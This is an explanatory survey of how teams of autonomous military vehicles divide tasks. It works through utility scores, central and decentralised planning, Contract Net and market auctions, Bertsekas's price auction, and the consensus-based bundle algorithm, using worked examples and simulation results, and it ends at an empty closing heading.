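# Negotiation and Task Allocation Among Autonomous Military Vehicles

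## What does it mean for military vehicles to divide tasks among themselves?

Uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels can work in teams that share a mission and exchange information about it. Every team has to decide which vehicle does which task, and when. Roboticists call this task allocation. It became a research topic of its own around 2000, with test problems ranging from exploration to robot football. US military agencies funded part of the work. A person at a ground station can allocate the tasks, one vehicle can allocate them for the rest, or the vehicles can work it out together. People often call this last approach "negotiating", though they use the word for rather different things.

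### A survey with four aircraft

Suppose four small uncrewed aircraft, A to D, must photograph three sites and keep a radio relay in the air so that the pictures reach a ground station behind a ridge. One of them fails partway through.

*A formal analysis and taxonomy of task allocation in multi-robot systems* (Gerkey and Matarić, 2004) defines a task as a subgoal that the mission needs and that robots can achieve independently of the other subgoals. A task can be discrete, like photographing the northern site, or continuous, like holding the relay. Holding the relay might also count as a role, which *Market-Based Multirobot Coordination* (Dias, Zlot and colleagues, 2005) describes as a collection of related actions. In this role, the aircraft climbs, holds its position, shifts when the others move and forwards their traffic.

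To compare candidates, each aircraft computes a score for each task. Gerkey and Matarić call the score utility and build it from two estimates on a common scale, the quality *Q* with which a robot would do the task and the cost *C* of doing it. The score is *Q* − *C* if the robot can do the task at all and the quality exceeds the cost; otherwise it is zero. A robot that would do a job with quality 20 at cost 10 therefore ranks level with one that would do it with quality 15 at cost 5. Invented scores for the four aircraft might look like this:

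| Aircraft | North site | Centre site | South site | Relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| D | 2 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

An allocation matches tasks to aircraft. The best one here sends B north, A to the centre and C south, leaves D on the relay, and totals 29. (No allocation can reach 30, the sum of every aircraft's own best score, because A and B both score highest on the northern site.)

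Suppose B then fails. Dias and colleagues explain that robots in a team can send each other regular "heartbeat" signals, and when one robot's signals stop, the others can offer its tasks to the team again. Moving a task from one vehicle to another during the mission is called reallocation. A might fly north after it finishes the centre. D could go instead, but the team would then lose its link to the ground.

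Task allocation depends on scores that are estimates, made inexact by sensor noise and a changing environment, so an "optimal" allocation is only the best that the team's information permits. Leaving a factor that matters to the mission out of the score does more harm. If the designers forgot to include the fuel for the flight home, for example, the team would allocate tasks efficiently according to its scores but lose aircraft. Gerkey and Matarić warn that the effects of such omissions can be "detrimental, if not catastrophic".

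### From fixed plans to bargaining

Vehicles can coordinate at four levels, and the least demanding for them is a plan fixed before launch. Planners on the ground give each aircraft a list of tasks, and the aircraft carries it out. This can be enough when the sites don't move. *A Survey of Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Robotic Environmental Monitoring* (2023) makes the same distinction: robots can plan stationary tasks in advance, but must plan during the mission for tasks that shift in space and time. Under a fixed plan, however, if aircraft B is lost, no other aircraft photographs the northern site.

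Deconfliction adds rules that keep vehicles from colliding or duplicating work, without any exchange of offers. Each aircraft might have its own altitude band and skip any site where it sees another at work. *A Survey of Research on Control of Teams of Small Robots* (Young and Kott, 2016), a US Army Research Laboratory paper, considers ground robots that guard a building under rules of this sort. They follow "virtual pheromones", digital markers modelled on ants' scent trails, which draw each robot towards the place that has gone longest without a visit. Aircraft following such markers would eventually visit the northern site, although none of them would have taken over B's task. But designers find it hard to foresee what a whole squad of such robots will do in unusual circumstances, and a clever enemy could exploit their simple reactions. *Analysis of dynamic task allocation in multi-robot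 systems* reports a similar difficulty. Coordination through local sensing alone is robust and copes with large numbers, but it is difficult to design because formal tools are lacking.

In allocation by a shared algorithm, the vehicles exchange information about which of them is well placed for each task, and each vehicle applies the same procedure to that information. Robot football teams commonly work this way. Each player broadcasts its score for every role, and all the players run the same calculation, typically about ten times a second. Other teams hold auctions, in which vehicles bid for tasks.

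Researchers often call this level negotiation because the robots exchange offers, compare them and reach a settlement. Young and Kott imagine two robots that meet in a stairwell and have to decide which of them will patrol it. One puts its cost at 15.3 and the other at 12.7, so the second robot takes the job. The robots have no conflict of interest, since both serve one commander who wants the patrol done at the lower cost, and neither has any reason to overstate its own. Descriptions of robots as selfish traders obscure this. In *TraderBots*, Dias and Stentz (2003) make each robot maximise its own profit, but as a method of computation. They write the rules for revenue and cost so that the pursuit of profit moves the team towards the best overall solution.

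Bargaining begins when the parties rank the possible allocations differently. If A and B belonged to one country and C and D to another, each government might prefer that the other's aircraft use their fuel on the relay. Each might then have a reason to announce a false score.

### Central planner, leader or neither

Some computer has to work out the allocation, and its location affects the quality of the plan, how much the team must communicate and what happens when a vehicle is lost. A central planner is a single machine that coordinates the whole team. *Collaborative Robotics Design Considerations*, a 2004 US Army paper by Batavia and Watts, describes the strictest version, in which team members communicate with each other only through the planner. In theory, no other arrangement produces a better plan, because the planner has the whole table of scores and can find the best allocation,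 which scores 29. Dias and colleagues object that in practice central planning is rarely feasible for large teams, requires a lot of communication, responds slowly to what distant robots notice and has a single point of failure. In the survey mission, if the planner is at the ground station and aircraft D, the relay, fails, the team loses contact with the planner just when it needs a new plan.

The communication burden of central planning is easy to exaggerate, though. With *n* robots and *n* tasks, a central planner needs *n*² scores, whereas an auction usually takes far fewer messages. But a robot can pack several scores into one message, so four aircraft with four tasks can report all sixteen scores in as few as four messages. Central computation also generally runs faster, so Gerkey and Matarić think that below about 200 robots, it is probably better to broadcast the scores and calculate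 the allocation centrally. However, their comparison of existing systems assumes a perfect broadcast channel, which a team under jamming does not have.

In a team with a leader, one of the vehicles does the planning. Young and Kott sketch a "chief robot" that receives the mission from a soldier, breaks it into tasks, assigns these to its subordinates, collects their reports and keeps revising the plan. As long as the reports arrive, the plan can be nearly as good as a central planner's, and the soldier can read, amend or approve it. However, the chief robot has to do a lot of computing, and gaps in radio contact delay its orders. If the vehicles elect their leader and then lose it, they can elect another, though they may lose some work in progress. To agree on a successor, they must still be able to hear each other well enough, and a team split in two by a hill may end up with two leaders.

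Fully decentralised robots act on local knowledge. They can respond to events on the spot, and no single loss stops them, but the overall plan may be much worse. In the table above, A scores highest on the northern site. If A takes it, B gets the centre, where it scores 3, and the total drops from 29 to 25. How much the robots need to communicate depends on the task. Georgia Tech's *Real-time Cooperative Behavior for Tactical Mobile Robot Teams* (1997) summarises simulations of foraging and similar work in which messages helped considerably when the surroundings gave a robot few clues to what the others had done, but were not essential when the work itself left such clues. For many tasks, elaborate messages gave little or no advantage over very simple ones.

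Most systems mix these arrangements. The TraderBots design, for instance, lets robots form temporary centralised sub-groups when that improves efficiency. *A comparative study between centralized, market-based, and behavioral multirobot coordination approaches* (Dias and Stentz, 2003) reports simulations with teams of various sizes. The market method compared well with the central optimum on cost and with robots following simple behavioural rules on computing time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulation, and Dias and Stentz designed one of the competing methods. Fast response is a main selling point of decentralised teams, but in 2005 Dias and colleagues knew of no formal study of response speed for any method of coordinating robots.

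### Why armed forces want decentralised teams

Military sponsors had their own reasons for accepting a worse plan. These already appear in the 1997 proposal in which Georgia Tech and Honeywell asked DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for about $1.2 million. They promised control methods for places where "individual agents may perish" and the enemy may use electronic countermeasures. Their robots would need little bandwidth and would not overload the operator.

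Radio is the most pressing of these concerns. Among small robots in towns and mountains, it is highly unreliable even without jamming, and every failed attempt at contact wastes energy and may reveal a robot's presence. Young and Kott suggest that two robots might open a radio link only when they can already see each other. Losses also matter, since small robots are cheap enough for a commander to risk them on purpose, so a team should not depend on one particular vehicle.

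People are also in short supply. The soldier in charge of a robot squad will probably have to keep fighting as a member of the platoon, yet experiments that Young and Kott cite suggested that running the robots needs a dedicated, specially trained soldier. For large groups, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) call direct control of individual robots both impossible and counterproductive in *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the United Nations disarmament research institute UNIDIR. People then have to command the group as a whole, by sending orders to one controlling robot, to several squad leaders or to all members at once. Swarming is attractive to a small army, and the Australian Army's 2018 robotics strategy identified it as a "force multiplier", according to that army's *Report on Applied Research Directions and Future Opportunities for Swarm Systems*.

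Young and Kott judge market-based behaviour harder to understand and control than a plan made by a chief robot, and behaviour that emerges from simple reactions difficult to direct. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* nevertheless finds military thinking moving towards less centralised and less direct command, in the hope of keeping the benefits of swarms while containing their dangers.

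Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) wrote in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a study of the risks and ethics of military robots sponsored by the US Office of Naval Research, that the proper architecture for groups of robots was still unknown. It could be a hierarchy along military lines, semi-autonomous sub-groups, or complete decentralisation. They expected that groups of ground vehicles would either have their functions allocated by the system or "negotiate with each other" about them, and thought that robots working as a team might need a chain of command. They also asked, without answering, how to decide when an aircraft and a ground vehicle disagree.

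### Easy problems and hard ones

However the team organises itself, some allocation problems are far harder than others. Gerkey and Matarić classify them by whether a robot can do one task at a time or several, whether a task needs one robot or several, and whether the team assigns tasks only for the present moment or plans ahead. The survey mission, with four aircraft for four tasks, starts in the simplest class, ST-SR-IA (single-task robots, single-robot tasks, instantaneous assignment). Small changes move it into a different class. An aircraft that can take photographs while it relays is a multi-task robot. If the ridge is so long that the signal needs two aircraft in a chain, the relay becomes a multi-robot task. When B fails, three aircraft face four tasks, so one task must wait and the team has to plan ahead.

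Long before there were useful robots, mathematicians knew the simplest class as the problem of assigning workers to jobs. Four aircraft and four tasks allow 24 allocations, and twenty of each allow about 2.4 × 10¹⁸. An algorithm doesn't have to check them all, because the score of each pairing doesn't depend on what the other vehicles do. The Hungarian method, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, improves an allocation through chains of exchanges, like the one that gives A the centre and B the north. When there are equal numbers of robots and tasks, its running time grows with the cube of that number. On a 700 MHz Pentium III, an ordinary processor around 2000, Gerkey and Matarić solved problems with tens of robots in under a millisecond and problems with 300 in under a second.

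Planning ahead removes the shortcut. Suppose B fails before any site is finished. One of the three remaining aircraft must hold the relay while the other two divide the sites and choose an order. There are 72 possible schedules, which is still a trivial number, but with ten sites there are about 120 million, and with twenty about 1.5 × 10²⁰. Such scheduling problems are NP-hard. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Simplifying the mission does not help much. *Heterogeneous Multi-robot Task Allocation for Long-Endurance Missions in Dynamic Scenarios* (2024) removes battery limits, differences in ability and tasks for more than one robot from its problem, and is still left with the NP-hard problem of routing vehicles from several depots.

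Tasks that need several robots are also hard to allocate because twenty vehicles can form more than a million groups, and a group's score need not be the sum of its members' scores. For example, a group that lacks a necessary sensor is worth nothing, however good its members are. Airlines face a related problem when they schedule crews, and approximate methods from that field solved many cases with hundreds of rows and columns in tens of seconds on mid-1990s workstations. In *Multi-Robot Task Allocation*, Aziz, Chan and colleagues (2021) study the version in which the team tries to complete as many such tasks as it can on a limited budget. They give approximation results and polynomial-time algorithms, whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size.

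The tasks in the survey also depend on one another. The best position for the relay depends on where the other aircraft are, and how far A must fly to go north depends on whether it comes from the centre. Gerkey and Matarić's 2004 classification assumes that tasks are independent, which they admit is a strong assumption. *A comprehensive taxonomy for multi-robot task allocation* covers problems with interrelated tasks.

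Even intractable allocation problems can have usable approximate solutions. When there are more tasks than robots, Gerkey and Matarić propose solving the first round of assignments exactly, then giving each remaining task to the best robot as robots become free. When tasks arrive one at a time, giving each to the most suitable free robot achieves at least a third of the total score possible with perfect foresight. No method can guarantee more if it can neither forecast tasks nor reassign robots. A team that can reassign its robots avoids this limit by solving the simple assignment problem again whenever a task appears.

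## How does an auction divide the tasks?

Auctions came into artificial intelligence with the Contract Net protocol, a set of rules for computers to share out work among themselves. Smith (1980) published it in *The Contract Net Protocol* from a Canadian defence research establishment, and the US agency that is now DARPA paid for part of the work. His example is a network of sensors and processors, spread over a wide area, that maps vehicle traffic. For each task, one computer acts as manager and another as contractor. These roles are temporary, and a contractor can split its task, announce the pieces and become their manager.

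### Announcement, bid, award, report

The exchange begins when a manager announces a task. In Smith's example, computer 25 can process signals but has no sensors, so it broadcasts a request for signal data. The announcement gives the type of task, the manager's position and a deadline. It limits bidding to computers in area A that have a sensor, and it specifies that bids must include the bidder's position and the name and type of each sensor. Computers that could not do the job do not reply, which reduces message traffic.

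Each sensor station ranks the announcements it has received by its distance from the manager that sent each one, and sends a bid to the nearest manager just before that manager's deadline. Station 42's bid gives its position and lists three sensors. Most later robot systems instead reduce the bid to a single number, such as the distance the robot would have to travel.

The manager then chooses a set of stations that covers its area with a suitable mix of sensors, and sends each of them an award. Station 42's award lists two of its three sensors. The selection is mutual, since the station has already picked the manager by distance. The manager does not notify losing bidders, because Smith thought that doing so would take too many messages. Bids are binding, so a station that has bid for two tasks may win both and have to do one after the other.

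The contractor can send interim reports during the work, and it sends a final report with the results at the end. The manager can stop the contract early. In the four-aircraft survey, the winner of the northern site would report when it had taken its photographs.

If nobody bids, the manager can ask for an immediate reply, and each computer answers that it is busy, that it is ineligible or that it ranked the task low. The manager waits if all are busy, and can loosen its conditions if all are ineligible. When there is plenty of work and few computers are idle, the idle computers can announce that they are free, instead of managers announcing tasks.

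### From computers to robots

Robots lose messages and break down more often than computers in a laboratory network. Gerkey and Matarić (2002), in *Sold!*, built a variant of Contract Net called MURDOCH for such conditions. They assumed that messages may go missing, that any robot may fail at any time, and that a robot may not detect its own failure. MURDOCH's robots therefore broadcast to all robots in range and never address each other by name. Broadcasting also takes fewer transmissions than messaging each robot separately. A designer breaks the mission into a tree of tasks, and the robot responsible for a parent task allocates the tasks below it and monitors their progress.

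Gerkey and Matarić tested MURDOCH on two kinds of task. In one, robots pushed a box together, which requires close coordination. In the other, a long-running experiment, tasks appeared at random and robots worked more independently. Robots with low batteries refused further tasks and went to recharge. To their knowledge, nobody had previously shown that auctions work on physical robots for more than one kind of task.

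MURDOCH allocates each task as it arrives, without planning for later ones. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed the market idea further with TraderBots, in which a robot can offer a task it has already won to the rest of the team, so a poor first award can be corrected. By 2005, according to Dias and colleagues, market-based methods had become popular among roboticists.

Uncrewed aircraft have also used auctions. Doherty, Heintz and Landén describe a Swedish prototype for emergency services in *A Delegation-Based Architecture for Collaborative Robotics*, which they tested in simulation and on aircraft. The prototype combines auctions with checks that an aircraft can meet a task's time, space and resource constraints before accepting it. An aircraft may delegate parts of its task to others.

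### Forming a team before the bidding

An auction needs bidders who together can do the whole mission. *Autonomous team formation and task negotiation among unmanned vehicles* (Lemmer, Mott and Avery, 2019), a patent that the Southwest Research Institute in Texas filed in 2016, describes a way for vehicles to assemble such a team without a human supervisor.

Their example is a mission to find objects of a certain kind and refuel them. People or software first break it into four tasks: search, observe, identify and refuel. Each vehicle stores a list of those it can do:

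| Vehicle | Search | Observe | Identify | Refuel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| 2 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | yes | no |

A vehicle with at least one useful capability periodically broadcasts a request to join, with a list of its capabilities. Any vehicle that receives the request compares the list with the capabilities that the team still lacks. If the list includes one of them, the receiver adds the sender to the team and replies with the capabilities of all known members. This continues until each task has at least one member that can do it. Vehicles 1 and 4 would be enough here, but no team can form without vehicle 1, because only vehicle 1 can observe. The other vehicles don't need to have stored anything about a newcomer beforehand.

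The members then claim tasks. Each computes a score from the task's priority, the time and resources it would need, and its confidence that it can do the job. It lowers the score of tasks that many teammates could also do, so that it favors tasks few others can do, and reduces this discount as its own plan fills up. A vehicle with a higher score than the current holder takes over the task. If a vehicle claims a task with a lower score, the holder sends a correction. The patent gives no test results, so it does not show how well these rules work when messages arrive late or not at all.

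### When the cheapest bid is the wrong one

In the four-aircraft survey, sending A to the site where it scored highest lowered the team's total. An auction can make the same mistake. Suppose that vehicles A and B must visit two sites, one each, at these travel costs in kilometres:

| Vehicle | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 8 |

The lowest bid is A's 2 km for site 1. If the team awards that first, B has to go to site 2, and the total is 10 km. If A goes to site 2 and B to site 1, the total is 6 km. A's bid was accurate, but it contained no information about B's alternatives. Going to site 2 instead of site 1 adds 5 km for B but only 1 km for A, so B should have site 1. A system that allocates tasks as they arrive, like MURDOCH, would reach the 6 km total only if site 2 came up first.

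In 1979 Dimitri Bertsekas, a specialist in optimisation, proposed an auction that solves this problem with prices. Each site's price starts at zero. A vehicle without a site adds each site's price to its travel cost there and bids for the site with the lowest sum. The bid raises that site's price by the difference between the lowest and second-lowest sums, plus a small fixed increment, here 0.25. The bidder takes the site, and any vehicle that held it must bid again.

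| Bidder | Site 1: cost + price | Site 2: cost + price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 0 = 2 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A takes site 1; its price rises to 1.25 |
| B | 3 + 1.25 = 4.25 | 8 + 0 = 8 | B takes site 1 from A; its price rises to 5.25 |
| A | 2 + 5.25 = 7.25 | 3 + 0 = 3 | A takes site 2; its price rises to 4.5 |

Both vehicles now have a site, and the total is 6. No vehicle pays anything. The price is only a number used to communicate how badly B needs site 1.

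The same reasoning works for any number of vehicles and equally many sites. At the end, each vehicle's cost plus price is within 0.25 of the lowest it could have had. Every possible allocation fills the same sites, so the prices cancel when we add this up over the team. The total cost therefore exceeds the minimum by at most 0.25 per vehicle, or 0.5 in this case. Since all the costs are whole numbers, the total must be the minimum. Without the increment, vehicles for which two sites had the same cost plus price would not raise the price when they bid, and might displace each other forever. A smaller increment gives a tighter bound but can mean many more rounds.

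The Hungarian method would also find 6, but it needs the whole table of costs in one place. In Bertsekas's auction a vehicle needs only its own costs and the current prices, although something in the team has to keep those prices up to date.

### Several sites for each vehicle

A survey often has more sites than aircraft, so the distance a site adds to an aircraft's route depends on the other sites on that route. Koenig, Tovey and colleagues (2006) compare three auctions for this problem in *The Power of Sequential Single-Item Auctions for Agent Coordination*. The robots must visit every site, need not return to their starting points, and try to keep the total distance as short as possible.

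The costs in the last example fit a straight road with B, site 1, A and site 2 in that order, separated by gaps of 3, 2 and 3 km. Either vehicle may now take both sites, but the best plan is still to send B to site 1 and A to site 2, for a total cost of 6.

In a parallel auction, the vehicles bid on all the sites at once, and each bid is the distance from the vehicle's present position. Vehicle A wins both sites with bids of 2 and 3 km, but it has to travel 7 km, because after site 1 it must turn round and drive 5 km to site 2. The error can be much larger. If ten sites lie in a row, 1 km apart, and a vehicle starts 100 km away opposite each one, each vehicle wins the site opposite it and the team travels 1,000 km, although one vehicle could visit the whole row in 109 km. Koenig and colleagues prove that the ratio of the team's total distance to the shortest possible total has no upper limit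 as teams grow.

A combinatorial auction lets vehicles bid on sets of sites. A bids 3 for site 2 alone and 7 for both sites, B bids 3 for site 1 alone, and an auctioneer finds the combination with the lowest total, which is 6. This always gives the best total, but every extra site doubles the number of possible sets. Calculating the bid for one set is an NP-hard routing problem, and choosing the winners is also NP-hard. Approximate versions exist, but they need more complicated software and don't guarantee the best total.

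Sequential single-item auctions award one site per round. Each vehicle bids the extra distance a site would add to its current route. Vehicle A wins site 1 in the first round with a bid of 2. In the second round, it bids 5 for site 2 and vehicle B bids 8, so A wins again, for a total of 7. In the ten-site row, whichever vehicle wins first can add the neighbouring sites for about 1 km each, so it wins them all. The vehicles can identify each winner themselves by listening to the bids.

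| Auction | Bids from 4 vehicles for 20 sites | Computation | Total distance at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 80 | fast | no limit |
| Sequential | at most 80 | fast, with approximate routes | at most twice the minimum |
| Combinatorial | about 4.2 million | NP-hard | the minimum |

The factor of two comes from *Auction-Based Multi-Robot Routing* (Lagoudakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2005), which gave the first such guarantees for a range of bidding rules and team objectives. The proof compares the winning bids with the shortest network that links every site to some vehicle. If the shortest link between a place already in the plan and an unclaimed site is 4 km long, a vehicle could detour along that link and back, so the next winning bid is at most 8 km. In total, the winning bids add up to at most twice the length of the network. The best set of routes also links every site to a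 vehicle, so it cannot be shorter than the network.

The guarantee cannot go below 1.5. If the three gaps on the road were all 1 km, A could win both sites and travel 3 km, when the best plan takes 2 km. Koenig and colleagues report that in experiments the results were usually close to the best possible. The guarantee also holds if, as a shortcut, a vehicle inserts the new site into its existing route where it adds the least distance, rather than recalculating its best route for every bid.

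The bound holds only under strict conditions. The map must be complete, and a journey between two points must take the same effort for every vehicle and in both directions. A detour must never take less effort than the direct route. Vehicles differ in effort if the team combines aircraft with ground vehicles, and a strong headwind makes the two directions unequal. The team's goal must also be to minimise the total distance. If the goal is instead for the last vehicle to finish as early as possible, no constant-factor bound holds. When the robots discover an obstacle, they can auction the unvisited sites again, but the bound then covers each auction separately and not the whole mission. The analysis also assumes honest bids, since one designer controls both the auction and the robots.

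### When the auctioneer or the winner is lost

Smith argued that no single computer's failure could completely block negotiation in a contract net, and that a manager could announce a task again if its contractor failed. In *Negotiation Protocol Comparison for Task Allocation in Highly Dynamic Environments*, Noack, Marsh and Shekh (2015) of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group tested Contract Net and several variants in a harsher setting, a simulation in which a "blue" team of software agents had to destroy stationary "red" targets. Team sizes ranged from 10 to 100 agents, and the researchers ran each variation 1,000 times. In one test all agents survived. In another the simulation destroyed the auctioneer after it announced a task, and in a third the simulation destroyed the winner after the award.

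When all agents survived, every protocol completed more than 99.9% of the tasks. When the auctioneer was certain to die, ordinary Contract Net completed none. A distributed variant, in which the agents send their bids to each other and each works out the winner, completed 90.7%. A hybrid, which starts with Contract Net and switches to the distributed variant when replies stop, completed 87.3%.

An ordinary Contract Net auction cannot finish without its auctioneer, and every auctioneer in this test failed, which explains the zero. Smith had in mind something closer to a real team with many auctioneers, where losing one would stop only its own auctions.

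The distributed variant needs far more messages than Contract Net. With 100 agents, 100 tasks and no losses, it used about 998,000 messages, while Contract Net used about 19,600. The hybrid used about 30,000, so it looks like the best compromise for a team that expects only occasional losses, at least in this simulation. But the simulated agents could always communicate perfectly, and sending nearly a million messages would matter most to a team with unreliable communication.

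When the winner of a task stopped working, the task remained undone under every protocol. Noack and colleagues suggest that the auctioneer should offer a task again if no result arrives in time, or that separate "sentinel" agents should watch for failures. Smith's design already included the first remedy, so the test shows the effect of leaving it out, not a limit of auctions in general.

In *Integrated Mission Specification and Task Allocation for Robot Teams*, Ulam, Endo and colleagues at Georgia Tech tested the value of reallocating tasks in simulated naval missions, with funding from the US Naval Air Systems Command. Teams of two to six robots had to neutralise nine mines. A command vehicle announced each mine, and the nearest available robot won the job. Over 50 runs for each team size, the auction teams typically travelled about half as far as teams in which a random robot got the job.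 Random choice is a low standard, though, so the comparison is little evidence of how an auction would do against a competent central planner.

Their tests with faults are more informative. Four surface vehicles cleared mines while the simulation slowed some of them down or disabled them. With disabled vehicles, teams that could not reassign tasks finished only 30% of their missions, while the auction teams finished more and worked faster. When vehicles merely slowed down, both kinds of team finished every mission in similar times, because a new auction took about as long as it saved. None of the runs included the loss of the command vehicle, which had stopped Contract Net in the Australian simulation.

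Sariel, Balch and Stack addressed unreliable underwater communication in *Distributed Multi-AUV Coordination in Naval Mine Countermeasure Missions*. They used a US Navy simulator to model two kinds of vehicle. Free-swimming vehicles had sonar that could detect a mine-like object within 30 feet but could not identify it. Seabed crawlers had cameras that could identify one within 20 feet. There was no permanent auctioneer, and any vehicle that intended to take a task announced an auction for it. The swimmers bid for whole regions because auctioning every point on the search route would have taken too many messages.

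The vehicles detected failures from each other's ordinary messages, without special heartbeat signals. In one run a swimmer failed and the other two divided its area. Because their information was uncertain, they left one point out of the new plan, but one of them later noticed the gap and went there. In another run, the team lost a swimmer and then gave a share of the work to a replacement that arrived mid-mission. A working vehicle that was out of contact could also appear to have failed, and another might then repeat its work. Sariel and colleagues accepted this repetition because it helped the team complete the mission.

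They then removed messages at random:

| Share of messages lost | Mines identified | Average time to identify all mines | Visits per search point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2,853 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 100% | 3,228 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 100% | 4,205 | 1.01 |
| 75% | 100% | 5,021 | 1.09 |
| 100% | 12.8% | not completed | 3.00 |

Even with three-quarters of the messages missing, the team identified every mine, although it took 76% longer than with perfect communication. With no messages, each of the three swimmers searched the entire area by itself. The swimmers could not pass on what they had found to the crawlers, so the crawlers identified only the mines they came across on their own.

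## How do vehicles agree without a leader or reliable radio?

In an auction, at least one participant must receive all the bids for a task. This may be impossible for a team spread along a valley, because each vehicle receives messages only from the nearest one or two. The vehicles can still settle on the same winner if each keeps passing on the best bid it has received. Engineers call it consensus when vehicles that communicate only with their neighbours end up with the same record of which vehicle has which task.

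*Consensus-Based Decentralized Auctions for Robust Task Allocation* (Choi, Brunet and How, 2009) introduced the consensus-based bundle algorithm (CBBA), which combines an auction with consensus. It has since become a standard baseline for new methods. Each vehicle claims tasks by bidding on them, then compares records with its neighbours. The vehicles repeat these two phases until the records stop changing.

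### Three vehicles and one site

Suppose vehicles A, B and C are in a line. B can hear both others, but A and C can't hear each other. All three could survey the same site, and A bids 8, B bids 5 and C bids 9. At first, none has received another vehicle's bid, so each records itself as the winner. In every round, each vehicle sends its record to its neighbours and adopts any higher bid it receives.

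| | A's record | B's record | C's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A, 8 | B, 5 | C, 9 |
| After round 1 | A, 8 | C, 9 | C, 9 |
| After round 2 | C, 9 | C, 9 | C, 9 |

In round one, A receives only B's opening bid of 5, which is lower than its own. B receives C's bid of 9 in the same round but can't pass it on until the next. So after round one A is still assigned the site, although C has already made a better bid. If A set off at once, it would have to turn back.

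In a longer line, a bid needs one round for each link it crosses. The network's diameter, the number of links between the two vehicles farthest apart, is 2 here.

### Building a bundle and losing part of it

With many tasks, each vehicle has to keep track of more than one winner and one bid. *Event Driven CBBA with Reduced Communication* (Sao, Ho and colleagues, 2025) describes the five lists that each CBBA vehicle keeps. The bundle contains the tasks the vehicle has claimed, and the path puts them in the order in which it will do them. Two more lists give the highest known bid for every task in the mission and the vehicle that made it. The last list contains timestamps showing how recent its information about each of the other vehicles is.

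A vehicle builds its bundle greedily, one task at a time. As in a sequential auction, its bid for a task is the amount the task would add to its total score, here calculated at the best position in its current path. Among the tasks for which its bid beats the highest bid it knows of, it claims the one with the largest increase, then recalculates its bids. It stops when the bundle is full or when it can't beat the highest known bid on any remaining task.

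Suppose a photograph is worth 20 points, minus one for each minute before an aircraft takes it. Site 1 is 4 minutes east of aircraft A, and site 2 is 6 minutes west. A claims site 1 with a bid of 16. If it then flies to site 2, it arrives at minute 14 and earns another 6 points. Going to site 2 first would add only 2 points, because it would delay the photograph of site 1 by 12 minutes. A therefore bids 6 for site 2.

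Now C outbids A for site 1. A's bid of 6 for site 2 is out of date because it included the detour through site 1. A could earn 14 by flying straight to site 2. CBBA therefore makes a vehicle that loses a task also release every task it added later. The vehicle keeps the tasks it added earlier, because their bids did not depend on the lost one. A can then bid 14 for site 2. Without this rule, B could take the site with a bid of 10, and the team would lose 4 points.

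Because vehicles release tasks, the highest bid in circulation may no longer be valid. If C claims a site with a bid of 9 and later releases it, a distant vehicle may keep relaying "C, 9", and no vehicle with a lower bid could claim the site. The timestamps prevent this. When two vehicles' records about C differ, the receiver checks which vehicle has the more recent information about C. It then adopts the sender's entry, keeps its own or clears the entry. It clears the entry if, for example, A's record lists B as the holder and B's lists A, since neither is claiming the task.

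### What CBBA guarantees

Under suitable conditions, CBBA always ends with no two vehicles holding the same task. The number of rounds is at most the network's diameter multiplied by the number of tasks the team can take on. Four aircraft in a line have a diameter of 3. If there are ten sites and each aircraft can hold three tasks, the team can take on all ten and needs at most 30 rounds to agree.

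The proof starts with the highest bid by any vehicle. No other bid can beat it, so it spreads unchanged and reaches every vehicle after a number of rounds equal to the network's diameter. The same argument then applies to the highest bid among the remaining tasks, and so on.

CBBA also guarantees at least half the best possible total score. On a network that doesn't change, it produces the same allocation as a central planner that always makes the highest-scoring award next. This greedy method earned 25 of a possible 29 points in the four-aircraft survey, but it can lose nearly half the possible score. For example, if each vehicle can take one site, A might score 10 at the first site and 9 at the second, while B scores 9 and 0. The planner gives A the first site, and the team gets 10 points instead of 18.

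The planner's total is still at least half the best possible total. When each vehicle takes one task, each award the planner makes rules out at most two awards from the best allocation: one that gives the same task to another vehicle and one that gives the same vehicle another task. Neither can be worth more than the award the planner chose, or the planner would have chosen it first.

These proofs assume that the network stays connected and does not change, and that all vehicles exchange records at the same time. The guarantee of half the best score also requires accurate information. Choi and colleagues show that vehicles with inconsistent information still reach a conflict-free allocation, but it may be a poor one. If B has the wrong position for the survey site and bids 12 instead of 5, all three vehicles will agree on B even though it is the worst placed.

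The most restrictive assumption is that a task must add no more to a vehicle's score as the vehicle takes on other tasks. Engineers call this diminishing marginal gain. In the last bundle example, site 2 was worth 14 points to A on its own and 6 once A held site 1. But when two sites are close together, holding one makes the other worth more, because the vehicle can visit both with little extra travel.

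The vehicles may then never settle on an assignment. Suppose vehicle A, site 1, site 2 and vehicle B lie in that order along a road. Each vehicle is 10 km from its nearest site, and the sites are 1 km apart. Each site is worth 20 points minus the extra kilometers a vehicle must drive to include it, and each vehicle can take both sites.

| Exchange | A's claims | B's claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
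| 1 | site 1 for 10, then site 2 for 19 | site 2 for 10, then site 1 for 19 | Each loses its first claim and releases its second |
| 2 | site 2 for 9, then site 1 for 20 | site 1 for 9, then site 2 for 20 | The same happens again |
| 3 | site 1 for 10 | site 2 for 10 | No conflict, but each can now outbid the other with 19 |

After the third exchange, each vehicle again bids 19 to add the other's site, and the cycle repeats. One remedy is for each vehicle to announce no bid higher than its previous one. All four opening bids would then be 10, and if ties went to A, it would win both sites.

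Some tasks also depend on what other vehicles do. A photograph taken from behind a ridge may be worthless unless another aircraft relays it. *Decentralized Task Allocation with Coupled Constraints in Complex Missions* (Whitten, Choi and colleagues) extends CBBA to such cases with two bidding strategies. An optimistic vehicle bids for the photography task before any vehicle has taken the relay task, while a pessimistic one waits until another vehicle has taken it.

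### When the network splits

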